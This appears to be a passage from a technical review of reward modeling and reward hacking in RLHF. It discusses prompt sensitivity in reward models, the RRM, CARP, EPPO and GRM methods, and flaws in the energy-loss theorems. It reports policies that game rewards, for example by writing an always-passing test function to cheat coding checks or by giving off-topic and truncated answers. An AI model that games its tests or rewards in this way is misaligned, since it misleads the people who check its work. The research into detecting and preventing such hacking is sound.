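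The table gives results for six reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset with four human-rated responses per prompt. The last two columns show how many standard deviations a model's score rises for each standard deviation increase in human rating, among responses to the same prompt. For the final column, every prompt was replaced with the same generic instruction.

| Reward model | Drop under a random prompt | Own prompt scores highest | Slope, own prompt | Slope, generic instruction |
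|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.45 | 99% | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.05 | 98% | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.19 | 88% | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.95 | 99% | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| URM-8B | 2.63 | 98% | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.57 | 99% | 0.54 | 0.21 |

All six models' scores clearly depend on the prompt. The drop in score alone would not prove that the prompt affects their preferences, because both responses in a pair could drop by the same amount. If a request for a poem replaced the router question, both answers might lose 3 standard deviations, leaving the margin between them unchanged. This could partly explain why Mao and colleagues saw stable margins in QRM-Llama3-8B.

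The slopes rule out a purely shared reaction. If f determined most of the ranking, they would persist under the generic instruction, but they fall by more than half in every model and turn slightly negative in three. On HelpSteer2, a newer dataset, more of the relationship remains, and Tulu-3's slope falls only from 0.30 to 0.23. The generic instruction is also an unusual input, which may itself disturb the scores. Even so, this is better evidence about preference models than the question-deletion results, which come from models with a different training goal and from solutions that make their questions largely inferable. In both studies, a wrong prompt matters.

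Random prompts are an easy test, however. On HelpSteer2, scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations when a random prompt replaced the original, 1.1 to 2.6 when the replacement was a related task, and 0.7 to 1.3 when it was a narrower version of the original question. Rewording the prompt moved scores by only 0.1 to 0.2. A large drop under random prompts evidently doesn't ensure that a model can detect answers that miss the point. ArmoRM had the largest such drop, but its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 category that tests for on-topic answers was 73%, against 96% for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B.

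The result also depends on formatting. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker that ends the response, Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B's drop shrank from 3.16 to 0.51 and URM's from 3.25 to 0.28. The reward head normally takes the hidden state at the last token as input, so these models may combine prompt and response at that marker. A test that omits the marker could therefore show a small drop even for a model that uses the prompt.

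### Whether pairwise training weakens prompt use

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with different losses on the same 6,667 pairs, using five seeds each. At 1.7 billion parameters, a wrong prompt lowered scores by 2.00 standard deviations after Bradley–Terry training and by 2.75 after training to predict each response's rating. The theory predicts a difference in this direction.

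But a Bradley–Terry loss that used the rating gap reached 2.60, while a model that predicted only "chosen" or "rejected" for each response reached 1.95. Graded labels therefore seem to matter more than whether the loss compares responses in pairs. Even the plain Bradley–Terry models gave a response its highest score under its own prompt 95% of the time.

### Adding responses from other prompts

In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy called RRM, which adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. In the first, a response to the prompt beats a response taken from a different prompt. In the second, two responses unrelated to the prompt are labelled as a tie. With the first kind, the router instructions might win under the router question and lose under a request for a poem. No fixed value of f can explain both results, so the model has to learn c. The ties also push differences in f towards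 zero.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares RRM with the plain loss and the paper's own method, CARP, on 70,000 pairs. CARP trains a separate decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the response fits the prompt poorly. It adds the difference in error between the two responses in a pair to the margin inside the loss, so that the reward model learns to score poorly fitting responses lower. The table shows RewardBench accuracy.

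| Base model and method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, plain | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 75.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CARP | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 76.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 84.38 |
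| Gemma-2-9B, CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 85.42 |

RRM improved scores on Reasoning and Chat Hard but lowered the Safety score by 14 points with the smaller model and 9 with the larger. A likely reason is that refusals of different harmful requests read much the same, so much of their value lies in f, which RRM suppresses. CARP has a related problem, because a refusal can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues switch off CARP's extra term for the most extreme pairs, but Safety still falls slightly.

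RRM does not always lower the Safety score. Mao and colleagues found that it raised the score from 0.67 to 0.75 when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on more pairs from the same collection. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM's ties to the Bradley–Terry loss, which may explain the difference. There is also some doubt about Mao and colleagues' baseline, because their plain 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.72, less than the plain 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on under a quarter as many pairs.

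Lu and colleagues also tested subtler mismatches by writing two long versions of each chosen response, one of them slightly off topic. On helpfulness prompts, the plain 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 64.2% for the CARP model. Responses taken from random prompts may be too obviously wrong to teach this distinction, since most of the models in *Poolwise* already identify them almost perfectly.

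### Prompt use before and after reward training

None of these studies compares how the same model uses the prompt before and after reward training, so they cannot show that representation drift causes the neglect they find.

The closest evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, who measured score gaps during training. On the length-biased data, prompt-related gaps grew, but prompt-free gaps grew faster. This suggests that the model learned a shortcut more quickly than it learned to judge how well a response fits the prompt, which is different from losing an ability it had at the start. Because the measurements are of scores, they do not show what information remained in the hidden states.

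*Poolwise* allows a rougher comparison between reward models and ordinary chat models that rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. On HelpSteer, a random prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's ratings by 2.92 standard deviations, compared with 3.45 for the Skywork reward model of the same family. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ratings fell by 2.24, while the drops for the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 ranged from 1.19 to 3.05. These results show no general loss of sensitivity to the prompt, but the chat models are not necessarily the reward models' starting checkpoints, and they score responses differently.

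A direct test would train two reward models from the same checkpoint on the same preference pairs, one with the network frozen and one with full fine-tuning. Both would then score responses under random, related and slightly altered prompts. Training a linear probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether a response fits its prompt would show whether fine-tuning had removed that information or the reward head had given it little weight.

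## Energy loss in the policy's final layer and its link to contextual relevance

A policy can become less sensitive to the prompt too. After enough training against a flawed reward model, it might answer the router question with general advice about online safety, because such advice scores well under many prompts. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect this kind of reward hacking to a change in the final layer. They study the policy's hidden states during reinforcement learning, not the reward model's.

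"The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF" reports that the vectors leaving the policy's final layer shrink during training, and that they change most for responses that exploit the reward model. These measurements are consistent across models. The paper also offers a proof that the shrinkage limits how much a response can depend on its prompt, but the proof has serious errors.

### Energy loss during reinforcement learning

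Miao and colleagues call the L1 norm of a hidden state, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, its energy. The energy loss of a layer is

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁,

where h_in is the vector that enters the layer and h_out the vector that leaves it. If a layer turns (3, −4) into (2, 1), the energy falls from 7 to 3 and the loss is 4. For a whole response, they average the loss over all its tokens.

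Final-layer energy loss rose gradually during PPO training in all four policies tested (Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B), on both general dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. It rose mostly because the layer's outputs shrank. Earlier layers sometimes showed a similar trend, but it varied more between models and datasets.

To test whether the rise in energy loss accompanies reward hacking, Miao and colleagues had to identify hacked responses. They had no gold reward model, so they asked GPT-4 to mark dialogue responses that contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request or kept repeating themselves. One marked response answered a question about soil for cacti and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors. Two human annotators checked 200 dialogue cases and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. GPT-4 was less reliable on summaries, so the researchers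 identified hacked summaries as outliers in InfoRM, a reward model that compresses its hidden states. The annotators agreed with 95% of these labels.

Across the models and datasets, hacked responses had higher energy losses than normal responses from the same policy. This consistent correlation doesn't establish that training changed how the final layer processes text, because each model's energy loss was measured on its own responses. Representation drift, by contrast, compares two checkpoints on the same text. If the trained policy writes long refusals and the original model writes short answers, their energy losses could differ even if both models would process any given text identically. Running the original model on the trained policy's responses would distinguish a change in processing from a change in the responses, but Miao and colleagues do not report such a test.

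### The theorems and their proofs

Miao and colleagues represent contextual relevance by I(X;Y), the mutual information between prompts X and responses Y. It is zero if the policy's responses do not depend on the prompt. If there are three equally likely prompts and each always gets its own distinct response, it is ln 3, or about 1.10.

Theorem 3 states that for any layer,

I(X;Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²),

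where E[·] is an average over inputs, σ is a positive constant, and α is the mean L1 norm of the layer's outputs minus that of its inputs. Corollary 4 adds that when the energy loss is below −α, raising it lowers the bound. Theorem 6 uses only the size of the output:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[‖h_out‖₁²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²).

Both proofs begin with the same four steps:

1. Information about the prompt reaches the response through the layer's input and then its output, so I(X;Y) cannot exceed the mutual information between h_in and h_out.
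2. For any probability distribution q over output states, that mutual information is at most the average of log p(h_out | h_in) − log q(h_out).
3. The layer always turns the same input into the same output. From this, Miao and colleagues conclude that the first term adds nothing, which leaves the average of −log q(h_out).
4. They choose q to be a bell curve over the output's L1 norm, centred on the mean norm, with standard deviation σ. The bound becomes V/(2σ²) + log √(2πσ²), where V is the variance of the output norm.

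The proof of Theorem 3 replaces the mean input norm, which appears inside V, with each input's own norm. The proof of Theorem 6 replaces V with the mean square of the output norm, which is never smaller than V.

Step 3 fails if hidden states are continuous, because the proof treats the density p(h_out | h_in) as at most 1 when it is an infinitely tall spike. One could repair this step by treating hidden states as discrete, since computers store numbers with finite precision. The single possible output would then have probability 1.

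But then the probabilities that q assigns to individual states must add up to at most 1. The q in step 4 violates this because it gives every state with the same norm the same value, and a space with thousands of coordinates contains an enormous number of such states. This makes q too large and −log q too small, so the bound can be lower than the true mutual information.

The three prompts above provide a counterexample. If their hidden states differ only in which coordinate is large, both before and after the layer, then all three energy losses are equal and the first term of Theorem 3 is zero. With σ = 1, the bound is log √(2π), or 0.92, which is less than the true value of 1.10. Setting σ = 2 raises the bound to 1.61 and restores the inequality, but the energy loss still contributes nothing to the bound.

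The extra step in Theorem 3 has a separate problem. Miao and colleagues justify the step with Jensen's inequality, but it holds only if the covariance between input and output norms is at most half the variance of the input norms. Suppose the input norms are 100, 120 and 140 and the output norms are 90, 108 and 126. The step fails here because it requires the variance of the output norms, 216, to be no larger than the variance of the energy losses, 2.67. A transformer layer adds the result of its computation to its input, so large inputs probably do tend to produce large outputs, as in this example.

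### Whether a higher energy loss lowers the bound

Even if Theorem 3 were correct, it would not support the paper's conclusion. The paper defines α as minus the mean energy loss, so E[(ΔE + α)²] is the variance of energy loss across inputs. A general rise in energy loss, like the one in the experiments, therefore leaves the bound unchanged. For example, losses of 10, 12 and 14 have a variance of 2.67, and if reinforcement learning adds 5 to each, the variance is still 2.67.

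The bound can respond to a general rise in energy loss only if α stays fixed. Miao and colleagues never say they fix α, and the averages in its definition change as the policy trains. Even fixing it does not necessarily help. The table shows E[(ΔE + α)²] for three choices of −α.

| Value of −α | Losses of 10, 12, 14 | Losses of 15, 17, 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Current mean loss, as defined | 2.67 | 2.67 |
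| Fixed at the starting mean, 12 | 2.67 | 27.67 |
| Fixed at 20 | 66.67 | 11.67 |

With α fixed at its starting value, a rise in energy loss raises the bound, but the argument depends on the bound falling. It falls only if −α is well above the starting losses, as in the last row. Because using the current mean always gives the smallest bound, the drop from 66.67 to 11.67 only means that a needlessly loose bound has become tighter.

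Corollary 4 holds for a single input whose loss is below the mean. Raising the loss of 10 to 11 brings it closer to the others, and the variance falls from 2.67 to 1.56. Raising the loss of 14 to 15 instead increases the variance to 4.22. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound rises once the loss passes their threshold, and they leave open how this affects contextual relevance. But the threshold is the mean, so some losses are above it unless all are equal. Hacked responses are especially likely to be above it because their losses are unusually high.

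Theorem 6 does not involve α, and its bound falls when the outputs shrink, but only because the last step of the proof replaces the variance with the mean square. For example, output norms of 90, 108 and 126 have a variance of 216 and a mean square of 11,880. Subtracting 20 from each norm lowers the mean square to 7,960 but leaves the variance, which gives the tighter bound, at 216.

An upper bound can also fall while the quantity it bounds stays the same. If prompts and responses share 1.10 units of information, that amount could stay at 1.10 while the bound falls from 6 to 4. For example, halving the final layer's outputs and doubling the weights applied to them would reduce the first term of Theorem 6 to a quarter of its value without changing the policy's responses.

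The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) nevertheless repeats the bound as the reason energy loss is a reliable warning signal. Energy loss may well be useful for monitoring, since it takes little compute and was associated with hacking in every setting Miao and colleagues tried. But those measurements, rather than the theorems, are the evidence for using it.

### Contextual dependency strength

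Miao and colleagues also tested the link to relevance directly. They used a measure called contextual dependency strength, which compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt:

(PPL(y) − PPL(y | x)) / PPL(y).

PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means a language model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. If the correct router instructions have a perplexity of 20 on their own and 8 after the question, their dependency strength is 0.6. General security advice whose perplexity falls from 10 to 9 would score 0.1.

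In the three policies tested, responses with excessive energy loss had lower dependency strength. The errors in the theorems do not affect this evidence because it does not depend on them.

Response length could explain part of the relationship between energy loss and contextual relevance. In a long answer, the opening paragraphs reveal the topic, so the prompt does little to make later tokens more predictable, even if the whole answer is relevant. Hacked responses are often long, and a token's energy loss might also depend on its position in the response. Comparing responses of similar length would show how much of the relationship remains.

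### Penalising changes in energy loss

To prevent hacking, Miao and colleagues propose EPPO, a version of PPO that subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − η |ΔE_start(x) − ΔE_policy(x)|.

ΔE_start is the final-layer energy loss of the policy before reinforcement learning, which is computed once for each prompt and stored. ΔE_policy is the current policy's energy loss, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 35, a change of 0.1 in energy loss lowers the reward by 3.5 points. Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change, it penalizes a fall in energy loss as much as a rise, although energy loss consistently rose in the experiments.

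PPO treats the reward for a response as a fixed number, so the penalty makes responses with unusual energy losses less likely but does not return the hidden states for a given text to their original size. EPPO could succeed mainly by steering the policy away from long or evasive responses. The final layer would then be a convenient place to detect these responses but would not be the cause of the problem.

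Miao and colleagues interpret EPPO as a form of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its choices so that it continues to explore. Their Corollary 5 applies the bound from Theorem 3 to the entropy of the responses, H(Y). To derive it, they set H(Y | X), the randomness that remains once the prompt is known, to zero, although this is also the randomness that entropy regularisation is meant to preserve. The assumption conflicts with their training setup, which samples responses at a temperature of 0.8, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. And as with relevance, keeping an upper bound high would not stop the entropy from falling.

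### EPPO's results and the judges behind them

For the main results, GPT-4 compares two policies' responses to the same prompt. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges can favour whichever response comes first. The table gives EPPO's results for Llama3-8B on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions from a different source than the training data.

| Opponent | EPPO wins | Ties | EPPO loses |
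|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Plain PPO | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 51% | 29% | 20% |

Plain PPO is a weak baseline. EPPO beats plain PPO more often than it beats the untrained policy, and plain PPO's win rate fell sharply late in training. PPO with a KL penalty is a more useful comparison because the penalty also prevented this decline. Miao and colleagues tried five KL weights between 0.0001 and 0.5, and the 51% in the table is from EPPO's narrowest win. Against the other four weights, EPPO won 56% to 65% of comparisons and lost 16% to 18%.

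EPPO's advantage is smaller in some settings. With Mistral-7B on harmlessness prompts, it won 36% of comparisons against PPO with a KL penalty and lost 34%.

Miao and colleagues suggest that EPPO does better because a KL penalty limits every change in the policy's responses, including useful ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides some independent support. It trained a policy on coding tasks where the policy could cheat by writing its own test function that always reports success. Without a penalty, up to 49.8% of responses did this. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the policy had learned little.

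In the EPPO experiments, GPT-4 labels the hacked dialogue responses, decides the win rates, and supplies the scores that Miao and colleagues used to show which value of η works best, so a quirk of GPT-4 could affect several results at once. They therefore repeated some comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two human experts, who did not know which policy had written which response. Against PPO with a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, EPPO won 50% and lost 23% according to Claude, and won 49% and lost 19% according to the humans, so the preference for EPPO is evidently not unique to GPT-4.

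All three judges could still favour longer, more detailed answers. The win rates are not corrected for length, unlike those from AlpacaEval 2.0 in the sum-to-zero experiments. In one printed example, about how serial killers avoided capture in the 1970s and 1980s, EPPO's answer is much longer than the KL-penalised policy's. It is also more specific, so the preference for it may be fair, but a length-corrected comparison would help to show how much length affects the win rates.

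Other alternatives to the KL penalty face the same difficulty. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, proposes steering training towards flatter regions of the loss, where it finds that reward models are more accurate. It too reports higher win rates than a KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. Such results suggest one can improve on the KL penalty, but they don't show which replacement is best. Experiments with a gold reward model, like those of Gao and colleagues, would at least measure the methods on a common scale.

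### Where policies drift

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured drift on identical inputs, using the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The reward came from a rule that checked the answer and its format, not from a learned reward model.

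Du and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here, 32 of 12,288). Separately trained autoencoders have differently numbered features, which makes checkpoints hard to compare. They therefore trained one autoencoder per layer on hidden states from all 13 checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The table shows the largest change in any feature's average activation.

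| Layer (of 28) | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The change is almost five times as large near the output as in the early layers, which fits Miao and colleagues' decision to focus on the final layer. The pattern across layers is more reliable than the sizes of the changes, because Du and colleagues elsewhere report changes of up to 0.81 for single features and do not explain the difference in scale.

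The features that grew respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Some of those that shrank respond to the objects and units in the problem. The policy's problem-solving did not get worse, even though these changes look like those of a policy that attends less to the prompt. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, while accuracy with the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Adding the growing features to the original model's hidden states raised accuracy with the required format to 19.2%. Most of the early improvement was therefore in formatting, a simple property that the reward required.

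One longer run ended in a form of reward hacking. On its training prompts, the policy cut its responses from 205 tokens to 9 by writing only an answer, and the reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems from other sources, so it had not lost the ability to write them.

Other studies broadly agree that later layers change most, but agree less on the size of the change. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning on tool use and found that CKA similarity between the two falls smoothly with depth. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found the largest changes in later layers. *PRISM* (2026), however, reports that reinforcement learning left the geometry of hidden states almost unchanged, as measured by CKA.

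The final layer can change a lot without losing information. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO, using 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. In the final layer, the average cosine between the two models' hidden states was 0.49. The direction that best separated the two kinds of prompt had rotated too, with an average cosine of 0.45 across layers. Yet a newly trained linear probe separated the reasoning problems from the factual questions almost perfectly.

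This was an easy test, since a classifier that used only word frequencies did almost as well. Nabi also did not train the second model, so part of the difference may come from something other than GRPO. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the energy-loss argument, which infers lost relevance from the size of a final-layer change.

None of these layer-by-layer comparisons is between hacked and unhacked policies. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* makes that comparison using weights instead of hidden states, and finds that the main directions of the weight updates shift much more in runs that end in hacking. It then restricts the gradients to directions taken from a clean run.

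### Penalising changes on the prompt

If reward hacking involves a change in how the policy represents its task, one could try to prevent that change at the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* does this with a prompt KL penalty. When a policy processes a prompt such as "How do I reset a home router?", it predicts the next token at every position, even though the user has already supplied the text. The penalty keeps these predictions close to the original model's and doesn't directly restrict the response. The policy computes the predictions from its hidden states at the prompt tokens, which it also uses to generate the response, so the penalty indirectly limits how those states can change.

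With this penalty, the hacking rate stayed below 3% on three tasks that allowed reward hacking, compared with up to 100% under standard training. True accuracy was at least as high. The method doesn't require changing the reward or listing known exploits.

Two further experiments tested whether the model's representation of the prompt has a causal effect on hacking. In the first, adding a steering vector to the hidden states at the prompt tokens gave better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy than adding it at the response tokens. In the second, swapping the hidden states at the prompt tokens between models could transfer hacking to one model or reduce it in another. Because these experiments intervene on the hidden states, they are stronger evidence of a causal role than the correlation between energy loss and hacking.

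An ordinary KL penalty on responses does not provide the same protection. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability that a policy assigns to its training prompts. With a response penalty, the policy's responses stayed close to the original distribution, but the prompt probabilities kept drifting.

When a penalty on prompt probabilities replaced the response penalty, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.4% to 33.6%. The method also gives more weight to prompts that are typical under the original model, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. The rewards came from an answer checker, and the main experiments measured accuracy and stability, not reward hacking.

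Both penalties depend on the policy's ability to predict text. They could not be applied to a standard reward model, because developers have removed its word-prediction layer.

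## Keeping the text-generation loss during reward training

A developer can apply a text-prediction penalty to a reward model if the model keeps its word-prediction layer. Yang and colleagues do this with their generalizable reward model (GRM). GRM keeps learning to predict text while it learns to score responses, which they hope will preserve more of what pretraining put in its hidden states. The penalty applies only to the reward model. They use policies later, to test how easily those policies can exploit the reward model.

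### Two heads on the same hidden states

GRM has a reward head and a word-prediction head, and both take the same final-layer hidden states as input. The loss is

L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text,

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, L_text is a text-generation loss and α is a small weight, 0.01 by default. The default reward head is a small two-layer network. A variant has an ordinary linear head, for which α = 0.001 works better. The word-prediction head plays no part in scoring, so a developer can discard it after training.

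The two losses act on different positions in the text. The word-prediction head uses the hidden state at each token to predict the next token, whereas a reward head usually uses only the state at the last token, which has no next token to predict. The text loss therefore affects that last state only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share.

The combination of the two losses predates GRM. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) trained models to judge whether a solution was correct and added the language-modelling loss to the verification loss. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) added a language-modelling loss on the better response when pretraining preference models, which then needed less data in later fine-tuning. *V-STaR* (2024) described the combined loss as the current way to train verifiers. Yang and colleagues added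 the argument that it protects the hidden states, and tested it on unfamiliar preference data and against reward hacking.

The closest earlier work, *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), used the same two heads to limit forgetting. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on general preferences and then on the preferences of one field, such as business or literature. The second stage normally lowered accuracy on general preferences. Adding a language-modelling loss with a weight of 0.1 prevented much of this drop and barely changed average accuracy on the new preferences (82.9% with the loss, 83.1% without). A weight of 1 lowered accuracy on the new preferences noticeably more. But adding the loss in the first stage, when the model was first learning preferences, lowered accuracy on every test set, and larger weights lowered it further.

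### Three text-generation losses

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_text. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the word-prediction head gives to response y, and π_start for the same probability under the starting model. The losses on one pair are

- DPO: −log σ(β log[π(y_chosen | x) / π_start(y_chosen | x)] − β log[π(y_rejected | x) / π_start(y_rejected | x)])
- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β log π(y_chosen | x) − β log π(y_rejected | x))
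- SFT (supervised fine-tuning): −log σ(β log π(y_chosen | x))

with β = 0.1. Only the DPO version with a reference model needs a frozen copy of the starting model in memory.

The DPO losses are an odd choice for preserving text generation because they depend only on the difference between two log-probabilities. If both log-probabilities fall by 50, the model has become much worse at predicting either response, but the DPO losses stay the same. The SFT loss rises when the chosen response becomes less likely.

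The standard SFT loss is s = −log π(y_chosen | x). Yang and colleagues added a sigmoid so that all three losses could use the same α, which changes the loss to log(1 + e^(βs)). Because s is never negative, the slope stays between β/2 and β, so the loss never flattens out as the Bradley–Terry loss does on a pair that the model ranks correctly. With β = 0.1, a 300-token response with an average loss of 1 per token has s = 300 and a new loss of 30.0, so in practice the new loss is the standard loss multiplied by 0.1.

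With α = 0.01, this amounts to a weight of about 0.001 on the standard loss, which is also the weight that worked best when Yang and colleagues tried the standard loss. After training on 40,000 pairs, the model with the standard loss scored 80.7% on HHH-Alignment, and the sigmoid version scored 78.7%. Raising the weight on the standard loss to 0.005 reduced its score to 72.4%, about 2 points above a plain reward model. The weight therefore matters much more than the exact form of the loss.

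### From an adversarial policy to a text loss

Yang and colleagues derive their penalty by imagining a policy that tries to exploit the reward model. The reward model should minimise

L_reward + γ max_π J(r, π), where J(r, π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_start).

J is the average reward that the policy earns, minus a charge for moving away from the starting model. A reward model does badly on this objective if it gives high scores to responses that a policy could easily find. The derivation then runs as follows:

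1. The policy that maximises J has a known formula, π\*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_start) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into a share α of the reward loss turns that share into a DPO loss on π\*, because Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels.
3. Under π\*, J equals the average of β log Z(x). To get rid of Z(x), Yang and colleagues assume that the rewards of some fixed set of responses average zero. J is then −β times the average of log(π\*/π_start) over those responses.
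4. They take the chosen responses in the dataset as that set. The π_start part is a constant, and what remains is an SFT loss on π\*.

The assumption in step 3 is harmless because subtracting a constant from every score does not change the Bradley–Terry loss. A condition like it is also necessary, since otherwise training could reduce J indefinitely by lowering all the scores together.

The argument holds up to this point, but it gives no reason to use a DPO penalty. The DPO loss on π\* is the reward loss in different notation, so replacing a share of one with the same share of the other changes nothing. Only the SFT term comes from the adversary. Yang and colleagues note that the two terms have different origins and suggest that this may be why SFT worked better.

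In the derivation, the rewards and the starting model completely determine the policy π\*. GRM replaces π\* with the word-prediction head, which has its own weights and shares only the hidden states with the reward head. After this replacement, the derivation still motivates the method but no longer proves that the method limits what an adversarial policy can gain.

In the router example, suppose the starting model gives the correct instructions with probability 0.5, the long irrelevant essay with probability 0.4 and a string of repeated words with probability 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, −2 and 3, and β is 1. By the formula in step 1, π\* gives the correct instructions a probability of 0.20, because the adversary puts most of its probability on the repeated words, and the SFT loss is 1.63. Lowering the score of the repeated words to −2 raises the probability of the correct instructions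 to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. The exact penalty would thus correct a bad score for a response that never appears in the training data. GRM loses this correction, because its word-prediction head can give the correct instructions a probability of 0.88 whatever score the reward head gives the repeated words.

Yang and colleagues gave up the exact penalty because it requires computing Z(x), a sum over every possible response. They tested an easier-to-compute substitute that leaves out Z(x) and encourages high scores for chosen responses. It raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 69.8 with 400,000 training pairs but lowered it from 64.5 to 63.2 with 40,000. These results are little evidence against the exact penalty, because the substitute lacks Z(x), the part that penalises high scores for other responses.

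### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The main experiments used the same base model and data as the earlier comparison with a frozen network. Unified-Feedback is the in-distribution test. HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers) are out-of-distribution. Each cell gives two accuracies in per cent, the first for training on 400,000 pairs and the second for training on 40,000.

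| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Average of three plain models | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| GRM, DPO | 73.8 / 70.2 | 79.2 / 71.6 | 73.4 / 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9 / 71.4 | 79.7 / 76.6 | 73.0 / 72.1 |
| GRM, SFT | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |
| GRM, SFT on pretraining text | 73.0 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 74.5 | 74.3 / 72.9 |

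With 400,000 training pairs, the SFT version of GRM scores 1.1 points higher than the plain model in-distribution, 6.4 higher on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 higher on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, the gains are 2.7, 8.4 and 3.9. On both out-of-distribution tests, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beats the plain model trained on 400,000.

Part of this could come from the reward head, since GRM had a two-layer head here and the plain model had a linear one. But the head is unlikely to explain most of it, because when Yang and colleagues varied α within GRM, setting it to zero gave worse out-of-distribution results than a small positive value.

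The last row of the table helps explain why the penalty works. There, the text loss used web pages, scientific papers and books instead of the chosen responses. This text contains no information about which responses people preferred, yet with 400,000 pairs it worked as well as the chosen responses. This fits the idea that reward training damages useful pretrained features and that continued training on text prediction preserves them. With 40,000 pairs, pretraining text gave nearly all of the chosen responses' gain on MT-Bench but only half of their gain on HHH-Alignment. The chosen responses may do better because they reveal something about the labels, or just because they are closer to the test data.

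A penalty that does not involve text, such as one on changes in the weights, might have worked as well as the text-generation loss, but the experiments did not test one.

Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head on RewardBench, which allows a cleaner comparison. Each cell shows the result for the plain loss, then for GRM with the SFT loss.

| Base model and training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
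|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 95.5 / 96.1 | 38.0 / 40.1 | 73.8 / 80.3 | 65.3 / 69.3 | 68.2 / 71.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 95.8 / 94.7 | 37.3 / 40.8 | 59.9 / 65.4 | 64.8 / 77.0 | 64.5 / 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 96.6 / 97.8 | 52.4 / 54.6 | 86.7 / 86.3 | 69.5 / 79.2 | 76.3 / 79.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 89.7 / 96.7 | 50.7 / 52.4 | 74.7 / 81.5 | 57.9 / 82.5 | 68.2 / 78.3 |

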